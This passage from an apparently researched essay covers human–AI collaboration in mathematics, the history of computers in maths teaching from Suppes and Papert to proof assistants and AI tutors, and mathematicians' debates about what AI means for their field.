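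The experiment had only 42 attempts and took place before agents that write code by themselves became popular. It also had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the people added anything that AI could not have supplied.

### Does the pair beat the machine?

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did include AI working alone. It used 396 multiple-choice questions, 228 of them in mathematics from elementary school to college level. The 650 people in the main study answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama 3.1. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

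Most of the loss came from how people asked the question. In cases where GPT-4o alone always got a question right but the pair got it wrong, GPT-4o had given the person the right answer only 36 per cent of the time. People often asked a related question and left out something important. For example, one item asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Someone who typed it without the four numbers would get no useful answer.

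Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same data. They pooled mathematics with physics and moral reasoning, and found that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which scored 71 per cent. Both findings could be true, because a pooled average can hide a loss in mathematics. The two teams may also have measured the models differently. GPT-4o does much worse in mathematics when it has to reply with a single letter than when it can write out an answer. In Riedl and Weidmann's figures, GPT-4o is 32 points ahead of Llama, whereas Chang and colleagues found a gap of 25 points when the models could write out their answers.

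Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering alone. People whose messages showed that they were considering what information the AI had did better with its help but no better alone. This suggests that a good mathematician could be poor at working with AI, though the participants were ordinary online workers and the questions had known answers.

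Experiments outside mathematics gave results similar to those in the mathematics part of ChatBench. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* objects that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a reanalysis, studies that told participants how their answers had turned out showed somewhat better teamwork. Mathematicians using Lean get that kind of feedback on every proof, so mathematics may suit human–AI teamwork better than most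 fields.

Chess has a longer history of such teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at managing the programs.

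Chess programs then improved until human advice was worth very little. Top correspondence players may still consult programs, but nearly all their games now end in draws, so a person has little room to show an advantage. The amateurs won while programs still had weaknesses that a person could notice and work around. GPT-4o has similar weaknesses, and the models that succeeded it have fewer. According to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), AI systems produced acceptable solutions to seven of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof project. There seems to be no controlled comparison of mathematicians with and without AI on such problems.

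### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider expected people to set the goals and criteria, propose hypotheses and judge the results. The AlphaEvolve study supports him most clearly on criteria, since the search was useless until a mathematician had worked out what should count as success. People also set the goals in all these projects, but the designers had planned it that way. That is evidence of what mathematicians want, which the survey confirms, but little evidence of what a machine could do if nobody gave it a goal.

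Both people and AI systems contributed hypotheses. People guessed the formula for knots, while AIM proposed the smoothness property, which the researchers recognised as essential. Lean has taken over part of the judging by checking proofs, but people still decide whether a statement is the right one and whether the result is worth having. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 also proposed and criticised many of the ideas, though staff chose the problem and passed ideas between groups.

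*The Mathematician Leads* (2026) defends Licklider's arrangement on different grounds. Its author, who worked with OpenAI's Codex, accepts that models generate ideas and says the mathematician leads by "remaining responsible for the agenda", the standards of evidence and the final claims. A mathematician can take this responsibility for a proof that a machine could have found without them, so the argument would hold even if the two together no longer did better than the machine alone. But the mathematician must understand enough of the proof to answer for it.

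## Computers in mathematics teaching, 1963 to 2026

On 12 December 1963 researchers at Stanford University demonstrated a program that taught elementary logic, and eight days later four sixth-graders, aged about eleven, tried its first two lessons. A mathematician who gives a tedious step to a machine usually wants only the result, but a teacher often sets such a step so that pupils learn to do it. Anyone who uses a computer to teach therefore has to decide which work the machine should do. Teachers later faced the same decision with calculators, computer algebra, proof assistants and AI tutors.

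### Suppes's logic lessons

The philosopher Patrick Suppes ran the Stanford programme with the psychologist Richard Atkinson, and John McCarthy helped to design its computer facilities. Suppes (1971), in *Computer-assisted Instruction at Stanford*, describes a typical logic lesson. The computer displayed some premises and a conclusion. For each step, the pupil typed the abbreviation of a rule and the numbers of the lines it should apply to, and the computer wrote out the line that followed. The rule DC ("deny the consequent") takes "if A, then B" and "not B" and gives "not A". This problem needs it twice:

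| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Jack is taller than Bob, then Sally is shorter than Mavis. | Given |
| 2 | Sally is not shorter than Mavis. | Given |
| 3 | If Jack is the same height as Bill, then Jack is taller than Bob. | Given |
| 4 | Jack is not taller than Bob. | The pupil types DC 1.2 |
| 5 | Jack is not the same height as Bill. | The pupil types DC 3.4 |

The program accepted any valid step and explained why an invalid one failed. A pupil who tried to use an "if … then" rule on a sentence joined by "and" got a message that the line was not a conditional. Suppes pointed out that a computer could diagnose errors reliably only because logicians understand inference well. It would be much harder in less tidy subjects.

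The pupil found the proof, and the machine wrote it out and checked it. People later divided the work with proof assistants in much the same way. But few children in the Stanford programme had such lessons. In 1968–69, 49 took logic and algebra, while nearly 6,000 did arithmetic drills, in which the computer set the questions and marked the answers. Suppes defended computer teaching mainly as a way to let each child work at a suitable level. In Time's *Teaching an Apple for the Computer*, he called it "the only serious hope for accommodating individual differences" in learning a subject.

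Because students could take any valid step, they could write many correct lines that did not help the proof, and the program could not detect what they were trying to do. Goldberg's *A Generalized Instructional System for Elementary Mathematical Logic* (1971) describes an automated prover that her group at Stanford wrote for the algebra problems and used to examine a student's unfinished proof. The prover could have completed the proof, but the program only gave the student a hint about how to use the lines already there. Students could also choose their own axioms, name the theorems they had proved and turn them into new rules.

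From 1972 Stanford taught its introductory undergraduate logic course entirely by computer. Suppes (1980), in *Computer-Assisted Instruction in Logic at Stanford*, reports that students needed an average of about 67 hours to pass, with a range of 30 to 140. One exercise listed statements about a topic such as the natural numbers, and the student had to choose a few as axioms and prove the rest. The program marked this work automatically. Marking it by hand is tedious because each student may choose different axioms. Students most liked the freedom to work at their own pace and at any hour, though one wrote: "Ever want to kill an inanimate object like a computer?" Suppes did not compare these students with others who took a similar course from a lecturer.

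### Papert's turtle

*CAI problems and prospects* (Feurzeig and Papert 1969), presented at a conference session that Suppes chaired, distinguished artificial teaching, in which the computer controls the student, from programming, in which the student controls the computer. Wallace Feurzeig, of the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had worked with colleagues to develop Logo, a programming language for children. Papert later wrote in *Mindstorms* (1980) that in many schools the computer was "being used to program the child", and that he wanted the child to program the computer. His complaint applies more to Stanford's arithmetic drills than to its logic lessons, in which the pupil gave the commands.

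Logo's best-known feature is the turtle, a small robot or a mark on a screen that draws a line as it moves. FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees clockwise, so repeating the two commands draws a square. To draw a triangle with equal sides, many people first try RIGHT 60, because each angle of the triangle is 60 degrees, but this draws a hexagon.

In *On Making a Theorem for a Child*, Papert (1972) explains how to work out the angles a turtle must turn to draw a shape. A turtle that goes round an equilateral triangle and ends up facing the way it started has turned through 360 degrees in three equal turns, so each turn is 120 degrees. The same reasoning works for any simple closed path, including a curved one. To draw a petal from two 60-degree arcs, a child works out that the arcs account for 120 degrees of turning, which leaves 240, or 120 at each tip.

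Children could go further with a short program that takes the length of a step and the size of a turn:

```
TO POLY :STEP :ANGLE
  FORWARD :STEP
  RIGHT :ANGLE
  POLY :STEP :ANGLE
END
```

The fourth line makes the program start itself again, so the turtle never stops.

| Command | Figure | Total turning in one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| POLY 100 120 | Triangle | 3 × 120 = 360 |
| POLY 100 60 | Hexagon | 6 × 60 = 360 |
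| POLY 100 144 | Five-pointed star | 5 × 144 = 720 |

The star crosses itself, and its turns add up to twice 360. This suggests a more general theorem, that on any round trip the turtle's turns add up to a multiple of 360. A child who wants the turtle to stop can make the program add up the turns and halt when the total reaches a multiple of 360. This relies on the converse of the theorem, which is true for POLY unless the angle itself is a multiple of 360, in which case the turtle keeps going in a straight line.

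The computer does the accurate drawing, while the child has to find the idea and can see at once whether it was right. Papert thought such theorems were better for children than textbook theorems because the children put them to use. By contrast, he wrote, "All you can do with long division is long divide". In *Mindstorms* he also hoped, more broadly, that programming would change the way people think, even without a computer at hand.

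### Logo and planning

Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, of Bank Street College in New York, tested the hope that children who program would learn to plan better in general, since programmers have to plan. Their *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984) reports two year-long studies at a private school in Manhattan.

In the first study, 16 children learned Logo and 16 did not. Half of each group were eight or nine years old and half were eleven or twelve. Children in the Logo classes averaged about 30 hours of programming over the year. The test was to plan the shortest route round a classroom for doing six chores, such as watering the plants, wiping the blackboards and feeding the hamster. A score of 100 meant roughly the shortest possible route.

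Pea and Kurland found no significant difference between programmers and non-programmers. At the second test the younger programmers' final plans averaged 86 and the younger non-programmers' 67, but this is weak evidence that Logo helped. The gap had been slightly larger four months earlier, at 70 to 47, and the researchers had picked programmers who had spent a lot of time on Logo. With only eight children in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

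The second study is more convincing because Pea and Kurland made the test resemble programming, so that any skill would carry over more easily. The children gave commands to an imaginary robot, and a computer rejected impossible ones and reported how long the whole plan would take. The best possible time was 900 seconds. On their third attempt, the 32 programmers averaged about 1,160 seconds and the 32 non-programmers about 1,135. The programmers were also no more likely to check or revise their plans.

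Pea and Kurland thought the teaching was the most likely reason that programming had not improved children's planning. Papert had encouraged teachers to let children discover things for themselves, and Pea and Kurland complained that "Teachers are told not to teach" without being told what to do instead. Their own results fit this explanation only loosely, because both teachers gave more lessons in the second year and the programmers still did no better. But those lessons were about programming, and nobody had tried using programming to teach planning.

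Papert (1987), in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, rejected the question of whether Logo produces thinking skills, comparing it to asking whether hammers and saws produce good furniture. He called this way of thinking "technocentric" because it treats a tool as something that acts on people by itself. A drug trial changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, but Papert wanted computers to change everything about how a class worked. If he tried to build an igloo in Boston in midsummer and failed, he wrote, nobody would conclude that ice is a bad building material. He also argued that many children use Logo intuitively, without planning, so a planning test measures the wrong benefit.

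Papert had a point about the test. According to *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment* (1990), Logo may do less for planning than for children's mental models of a problem. Papert also cited a conventional trial by Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo at Kent State University, in which children who used Logo improved more on a range of thinking tests than children who used teaching programs. As he said, using many tests gave Logo more opportunities to show a benefit, but it also made a benefit more likely to appear by chance.

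The igloo argument is weaker, because no trial can count against Logo if good results are credited to Logo and bad results are blamed on the classroom. Pea and Kurland were also testing a claim that people had made. In The Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*, Pea told a reporter that every article assumed children learned thinking skills just by programming. *Mindstorms* itself says that learning to use computers can change the way children learn everything else.

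Logo seems to have worked better as a way to learn a particular subject. In one Boston public school, fourth-graders spent a semester designing Logo software to teach fractions. Afterward they understood fractions better than two comparison classes that had the same ordinary lessons, although the Logo students had also spent much more time thinking about fractions.

### Buchberger's white box and black box

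By the late 1980s a computer algebra system could do most of the integrals in a first-year course, and teachers had to decide whether students should still learn to do them by hand. In *Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990), the Austrian mathematician Bruno Buchberger proposed dividing the study of each topic into two phases. Students first learn the theory completely and work through examples in full detail (the "white box" phase), then let the software solve such problems (the "black box" phase).

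Suppose students learning integration by substitution are asked to integrate 2x · cos(x²). By the chain rule, the derivative of sin(x²) is cos(x²) · 2x, so the answer is sin(x²) + C. *Why teach calculus in the age of AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2025) describes substitution as "just the chain rule for derivatives, read backwards". A student who types the integral into a computer gets the same answer but may never notice the connection to the chain rule.

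A year later the same students might study a population P that grows according to dP/dt = P(1 − P). To solve the equation, they need the integral of 1/(P(1 − P)), which is ln(P/(1 − P)). This gives P = 1/(1 + Ae^(−t)), where the constant A depends on the starting population. Since the integral is now routine, the software can do it while the students think about why the population levels off at 1. Buchberger said that his principle applies recursively. Integration, a white box in the calculus course, becomes a black box in the course on differential equations. During the calculus course, the computer can do the algebra that students learned at school.

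The mathematician Doron Zeilberger welcomed Buchberger's principle as a compromise in *My Two Favorite Pedagogical Principles by Two of my Favorite Mathematicians*. His colleagues George Andrews and Dick Askey wanted to ban even calculators because they feared students would lose their feel for numbers. Zeilberger agreed with Buchberger that a student should first work through a simple but non-trivial example with pencil and paper, and suggested adding a stage called the "Gray Box".

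The word "completely" is a difficulty, because software that integrates by Risch's method does not use the tricks that students learn, and very few students ever study the theory behind it. Learning to integrate by hand therefore does not teach them how the software works. It teaches them what an integral means and how to recognise a wrong answer, which may be enough. The principle also leaves open how much practice a student needs before moving on, which is a question for experiments.

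### What the calculator studies measured

Schools had already run many experiments of this kind with calculators. In *A Critique of Technocentrism in Thinking About the School of the Future*, Papert argued that it was technocentric to ask whether calculators would make children lazy about adding. But researchers could at least compare pupils who used calculators with pupils who did not, and then take the calculators away.

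In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 research reports on calculators in American schools. Pupils who had a calculator during the test did much better than pupils who worked on paper. More importantly, average pupils who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did better at basic skills on paper tests than those who had not, in every grade except Grade 4, where sustained use seemed to do harm. Pupils of nine or ten are often still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator may replace the practice they need. But one bad result among a dozen grades examined separately may also be due to chance.

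In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 later studies and found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both the lessons and the tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hold pupils back. In both reviews, pupils who used calculators had better attitudes to mathematics.

These findings are reassuring only about the kind of use the experiments covered. Most pupils used calculators in addition to ordinary teaching, which included practice on paper, so the reviews cannot show what would happen if schools dropped that practice. An average over dozens of studies can also hide classes where the calculator did harm. And a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, so a pupil with a word problem still has to decide whether to multiply or divide.

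### Proof assistants in the classroom

Teachers began using proof assistants soon after the first ones appeared. Andrzej Trybulec and two colleagues taught logic with a version of Mizar in 1975. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that such programs are still rare in mathematics teaching. One reason it gives is that students must first learn a formal language. Another is that a program that only checks validity cannot point out that a correct proof is needlessly complicated. Suppes's logic lessons could not do this either.

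Many students meet Lean through the *Natural Number Game*, which Kevin Buzzard developed with Mohammad Pedramfar. The player starts with the number 0, an operation S that gives the next number, and two rules for addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The first rule says what happens when 0 is on the right. One of the early tasks is to prove that 0 + n = n, with 0 on the left. The player uses induction:

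1. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
2. Suppose that 0 + d = d. The second rule gives 0 + S(d) = S(0 + d).
3. Replacing 0 + d with d turns the right-hand side into S(d), which finishes the proof.

Players type a tactic for each step and watch the goal change. Once they have proved 0 + n = n, they can use it in a single step. The game thus follows Buchberger's principle quite closely. Lean's stronger tactics could prove all the early levels at once, but the player receives tactics only gradually.

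*Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025), a survey, reports that teachers thought proof assistants did little to teach students how mathematicians write, because the formal languages look like computer code and demand so much detail that they hide the main ideas. Several groups have therefore developed controlled natural languages, in which students write sentences from a fixed stock that a computer can interpret. Patrick Massot, who wrote the blueprint software, made one for Lean. Waterproof, from Eindhoven University of Technology, provides one for Rocq, formerly called Coq. To prove that a suitable number exists, a student might write "Choose y := 14" and then has to show that 14 is suitable.

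Otte, Bos and colleagues (2026), in *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course*, measured whether these habits carry over to paper. Seven groups of first-year students at Utrecht University took the same course. Pim Otte and Johan Commelin, who had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, offered Waterproof to the two groups they taught. Of the 80 students who took part in the study, 34 were in those groups, and 16 of them completed at least five Waterproof exercises. In the second week, everyone wrote proofs on paper in a quiz. The researchers counted how often each kind of step occurred:

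| Step in the written proof | Active Waterproof users | Others in the same two groups | The five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a specific object that has the required property | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Splitting an "or" into cases | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Announcing a case | 4.31 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Stating a conclusion | 1.62 | 2.06 | 2.20 |

Active users of Waterproof wrote out more of the reasoning. Students who had the same teachers but hardly used the software wrote much like those in the other groups, so the teachers were probably not the cause. But students chose whether to use Waterproof, and those who did may already have been more careful writers. Quiz grades rose slightly with the number of exercises completed, but the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Students' school mathematics grades predicted their results much better.

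*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025), a Zurich study, compares the proofs and exam results of students who volunteered for eleven Lean sessions over a semester with those of other students. It has the same weakness, since students who volunteer for extra sessions are likely to differ from the others already.

*LeanTutor* (2026) describes a system in which students write ordinary proofs and an AI model translates them, out of the students' sight, into Lean for checking. Students avoid the struggle with syntax but lose the practice in precise writing that Waterproof seems to give. The translation may also hide mistakes, since the model may supply precision that the student's proof lacked.

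### The Turkish experiment with GPT-4

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave pupils access to a program that could attempt an entire homework problem, including choosing the method. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic. In each session, a teacher went over the topic, then the pupils practised problems and took a test without books or computers.

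The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three ways of practising:

- The control group had only their books and notes.
- A second group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- A third group had GPT Tutor. It used the same model, but with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. For each problem the researchers also supplied the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

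| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with the control group | Score on the test without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 per cent more | 17 per cent lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127 per cent more | About the same |

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the percentages relative to the control group. Since no group can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems, a gain of 127 per cent means the control group solved fewer than 44 per cent. The problems were hard for these pupils, so there was plenty of room for help.

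Pupils with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, later said that pupils use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning". Some pupils may have learned less because they copied, and others because they followed bad explanations. GPT-4 gave the right answer to only about half the problems, and its method was wrong in 42 per cent of cases. A model from 2026 would make far fewer mistakes, which should remove the problem of bad explanations but would make copying even more tempting.

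Pupils who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but learned no more. Its hints prevented the loss of learning seen with GPT Base. Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had.

### Trials that agree and trials that do not

Researchers have since found similar losses in other settings. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both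 effects in its title.

Teachers may face the same temptation. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a later draft study by Sungu's team, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Pupils whose teachers used AI scored lower on standardised final exams, and the harm was greatest where the teacher was already weak. Sungu attributed this to teachers delegating work they should have done themselves.

Other trials found gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard taught 194 physics students one topic in an active class, where students solve problems together, and another with an AI tutor at home. The team reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that the students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The designers had written the lessons and step-by-step solutions into the tutor, and it led the students through the material in small steps. Like the Turkish researchers,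 though, Kestin's team tested students soon after the lesson.

The most favourable trial of AI tutoring in mathematics was run in 2025 by Google DeepMind and the British teaching company Eedi, with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Pupils who got a question wrong could chat with a tutor. Human tutors wrote the messages for one group. For the other, Google's model LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM then solved 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those with human tutors. The trial was small and exploratory, and the companies that ran it sell the platform and make the model. It did not test what pupils do with a chatbot when unsupervised.

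The trials tested different uses of AI, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Learning suffered most when pupils could ask the AI for the answer to the problem they were working on. The two favourable trials gave pupils an AI tutor that guided them through the work, and a human tutor also supervised LearnLM. But GPT Tutor withheld answers too and produced no gain, so this kind of design does not guarantee that pupils learn more.

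### Skill without the tool

A learner has a lasting skill if they can use it later, on a new problem, without the tool. Scores from practice with the tool do not measure this. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Tutor would have looked like the most successful learners in the experiment if nobody had tested them without it.

The most important factor seems to be whether the learner still carries out the step that the lesson teaches. The calculator studies fit this account. A pupil who is learning which operation a problem needs can safely leave the arithmetic to a calculator, but one who is learning to multiply probably cannot. The logic pupils at Stanford left the writing to the computer but chose every step. Pupils could leave every step to GPT Base, including the choice of how to begin. Many pupils who asked it for answers never had to get unstuck by themselves, and GPT Tutor's hints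 may have spared others that effort too.

This account explains the results after the fact, and few experiments have tested it directly. A good test would give all learners the same tool and vary only which step it does for them. Most trials of AI tutors also end within a day or a few weeks, which is too soon to tell whether any effects last.

It is also fair to ask why a pupil needs the skill if the tool will always be available. The 2024 abstract of the Turkish study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, argues that AI makes mistakes and that experts must be able to check its work. That argument was strong when GPT-4 got half of a school's practice problems wrong, but it is weaker in 2026, at least for school algebra. Papert's reason has lasted better, because he cared about the ideas that a person learns from the computer and uses to think elsewhere. Engelbart also counted training as part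 of any system that augments a person.

Most students in a course at Utrecht stopped using Waterproof after the third week. In the final exam, written on paper and in Dutch, one of the active users had to show that a function reaches every element of a certain set. After choosing a value for x, the student added in brackets "Indeed, x ∈ A" to confirm that x belonged to the right set, as Waterproof would have required.

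## What mathematicians and AI companies want from the machine, 2022 to 2026

Research mathematicians have rarely needed to decide what their work is for. Tao (2026) knew of no official list of the goals of mathematics, so he started one in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. His list includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation, sustaining a community and creating works of lasting beauty.

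Tao pointed out that progress towards one of these goals used to bring progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, students then learned it, and eventually it reached a textbook. Mathematicians could reward the solution and leave the other goals unstated. Once a machine produces solutions directly, progress towards one goal may no longer bring progress towards the others. Tao expects the AI industry to make this worse, because it profits from results that it can announce.

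He therefore asked what mathematicians actually want when they say they want a problem solved, and arrived at five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. They work it into the standard theory that the next generation learns.

AI has mostly sped up the first two stages. Tao expects proofs to pile up at every stage, as machines find them faster than anyone can verify, explain or referee them, or work them into the standard theory. He calls this "proof abundance". By the summer of 2026, websites that collect open problems, such as one for Paul Erdős's, held dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had vouched for.

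Tao also warned that an explanation can be too smooth. As a young man he struggled through the difficult papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain and came to understand how Bourgain thought. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. If an AI smooths these out, the text becomes harder to learn from, even though it is easier to read.

Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the hardest to automate. That seems right for now, but that stage includes stating each result in its natural generality and connecting it to related results. AI systems already do some work of this kind for the Lean library TauCeti.

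### Collaborator or machine mathematician

Some companies promise a machine that does mathematics itself. The start-up Harmonic says its aim is "mathematical superintelligence", and Axiom set out to build an AI mathematician. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a broader goal, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The number theorist Ken Ono left academia to join Axiom. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ono told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley: "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), angry questions interrupted him on every slide.

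Other announcements present AI as a collaborator. Math Inc. introduced Gauss as an agent to help expert mathematicians with formal verification. Google DeepMind named one of its systems "AI co-mathematician", and OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture in an article about working with academic communities.

The companies' work fits these descriptions only loosely. DeepMind also built AlphaProof, which searches for proofs on its own. OpenAI ran its model on about 4,000 problems in one go, which is hardly a collaboration with the people who work on them. Anthropic named Claude as the author on its August paper about the zeta function. Two months earlier, a group of mathematicians had issued the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to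 humans, not automated systems.

A company may also promise a collaborator because its system cannot yet work alone. In September 2025 Gauss still needed experts to outline the proof of the prime number theorem for it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that Lean's founder, Leonardo de Moura, emphasised at a Stanford symposium in the spring of 2026 that people would have to guide such tools even as they improved. By that autumn Anthropic's system had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem faster than any human guide could work.

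Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, announced that he would work for DeepMind for a while and keep his professorship in Toronto. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he ended his medal lecture by suggesting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proofs and would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. He thought that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost", and that it was all right to grieve for it.

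Alex Kontorovich, who had designed a four-agent plan for formalising textbooks, was blunter about the companies' motives in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He said of theorems that "AI companies value them because they're great at marketing", and that the companies would soon need something more useful to the world. He had predicted that no company would bother competing for an Olympiad gold medal in 2026, since a released model could already get full marks.

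His account fits the companies' preference for famous problems. If he is right, their interest in mathematics could end as suddenly as it began. But companies also use mathematics to train and test general reasoning, because a program can check the answers, and they will still have that reason to continue after the publicity fades.

*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, observes that chief executives and employees of AI start-ups are vastly over-represented among those who announce the end of human mathematics. This is a good reason to discount their forecasts, but not to doubt the proofs, which anyone can check.

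### Understanding as the product

David Bessis left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning company. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) separates "official" mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms, from "secret" mathematics, the intuitions and mental techniques that people use to do mathematics. He complains that the profession rewards only the official kind. Under its unwritten rules, he writes, "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

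His evidence comes from his own career. In one paper he generalised the axioms of Garside theory, a small branch of algebra. The main theorem took only a few pages to prove, but it was hard to sense that something like it should exist and to find definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal. He then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, which made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

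The story shows that the less original work can bring the greater reputation. But the profession is not quite as blind as Bessis says, because other mathematicians have cited the unpublished paper dozens of times and a 700-page book uses its language. Nor does the story show that finding the right definitions will remain a human job, since a machine will do that too if Tsimerman is right.

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed an experiment that bears on this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes his "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no access to outside data or theory. The statement needs only multiplication. Expand the infinite product

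q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − …

The conjecture is that for every prime p, the coefficient of qᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limits are about ±90.5, and the coefficient is −24. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 with algebraic geometry that several mathematicians had developed over decades. A prover that succeeded would have had to invent a theory of its own or find a much simpler proof. A failure would be harder to interpret, because no single person could have proved the conjecture from its elementary statement either.

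In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue more generally that theorems are the wrong thing to count. They deny that a proof is valuable because someone could turn it into a formal one. In their view, logic is a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, much as a theory of gravity is a model of how planets move. A mismatch can therefore be the model's fault, as it is when Mercury departs slightly from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. A proof can be useful without being correct, they argue, since some of Henri Poincaré's mistaken arguments helped later mathematicians understand the subject. They also argue that correctness is not enough, borrowing a thought experiment from Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could say whether any statement is true.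 Rav thought that it would fulfil a formalist's dream and ruin mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while they look for proofs.

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that "mere generation of correct proofs is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". They do not object to using a computer to prove what mathematicians already want to know, as long as people can read the proof and learn from it.

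That last condition is too strict. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer needed the assumption, even though nobody yet understood the whole proof. The new algorithm for 3SUM also undermined many deductions about which problems are hard, and knowing that the algorithm was correct was enough to establish this. In both cases, knowing only the answer was useful because people had spent decades connecting the question to other questions. A correct proof of an arbitrary statement would not have had such consequences, so Weatherall and Wolfson are right about machines that produce theorems at random.

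Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that Tao's lecture and a panel Emily Riehl moderated the next day dealt largely with how mathematicians should adapt to AI provers and the companies that own them. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) is uncomfortable with the idea that "AI for mathematics" means asking AI to prove theorems, and argues for a broader and more optimistic view. At the congress, for example, Geordie Williamson described using AI to explore problems and build intuition, and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb spoke about medical imaging, where AI improves the methods and mathematics supplies guarantees about the results.

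Avigad finds encouragement in history. In 1888 Richard Dedekind defined the natural numbers by their abstract properties, in a style that many mathematicians resisted. In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that a modern textbook on his subject made him think of "a pig broken into a beautiful garden", and feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century if such abstraction continued. Mathematics survived, so disgust at a new style is poor evidence of decline. But Dedekind's followers still did the thinking themselves. Avigad says the mathematicians he talks to worry mainly about losing that, since it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds.

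### Does Aaronson disagree?

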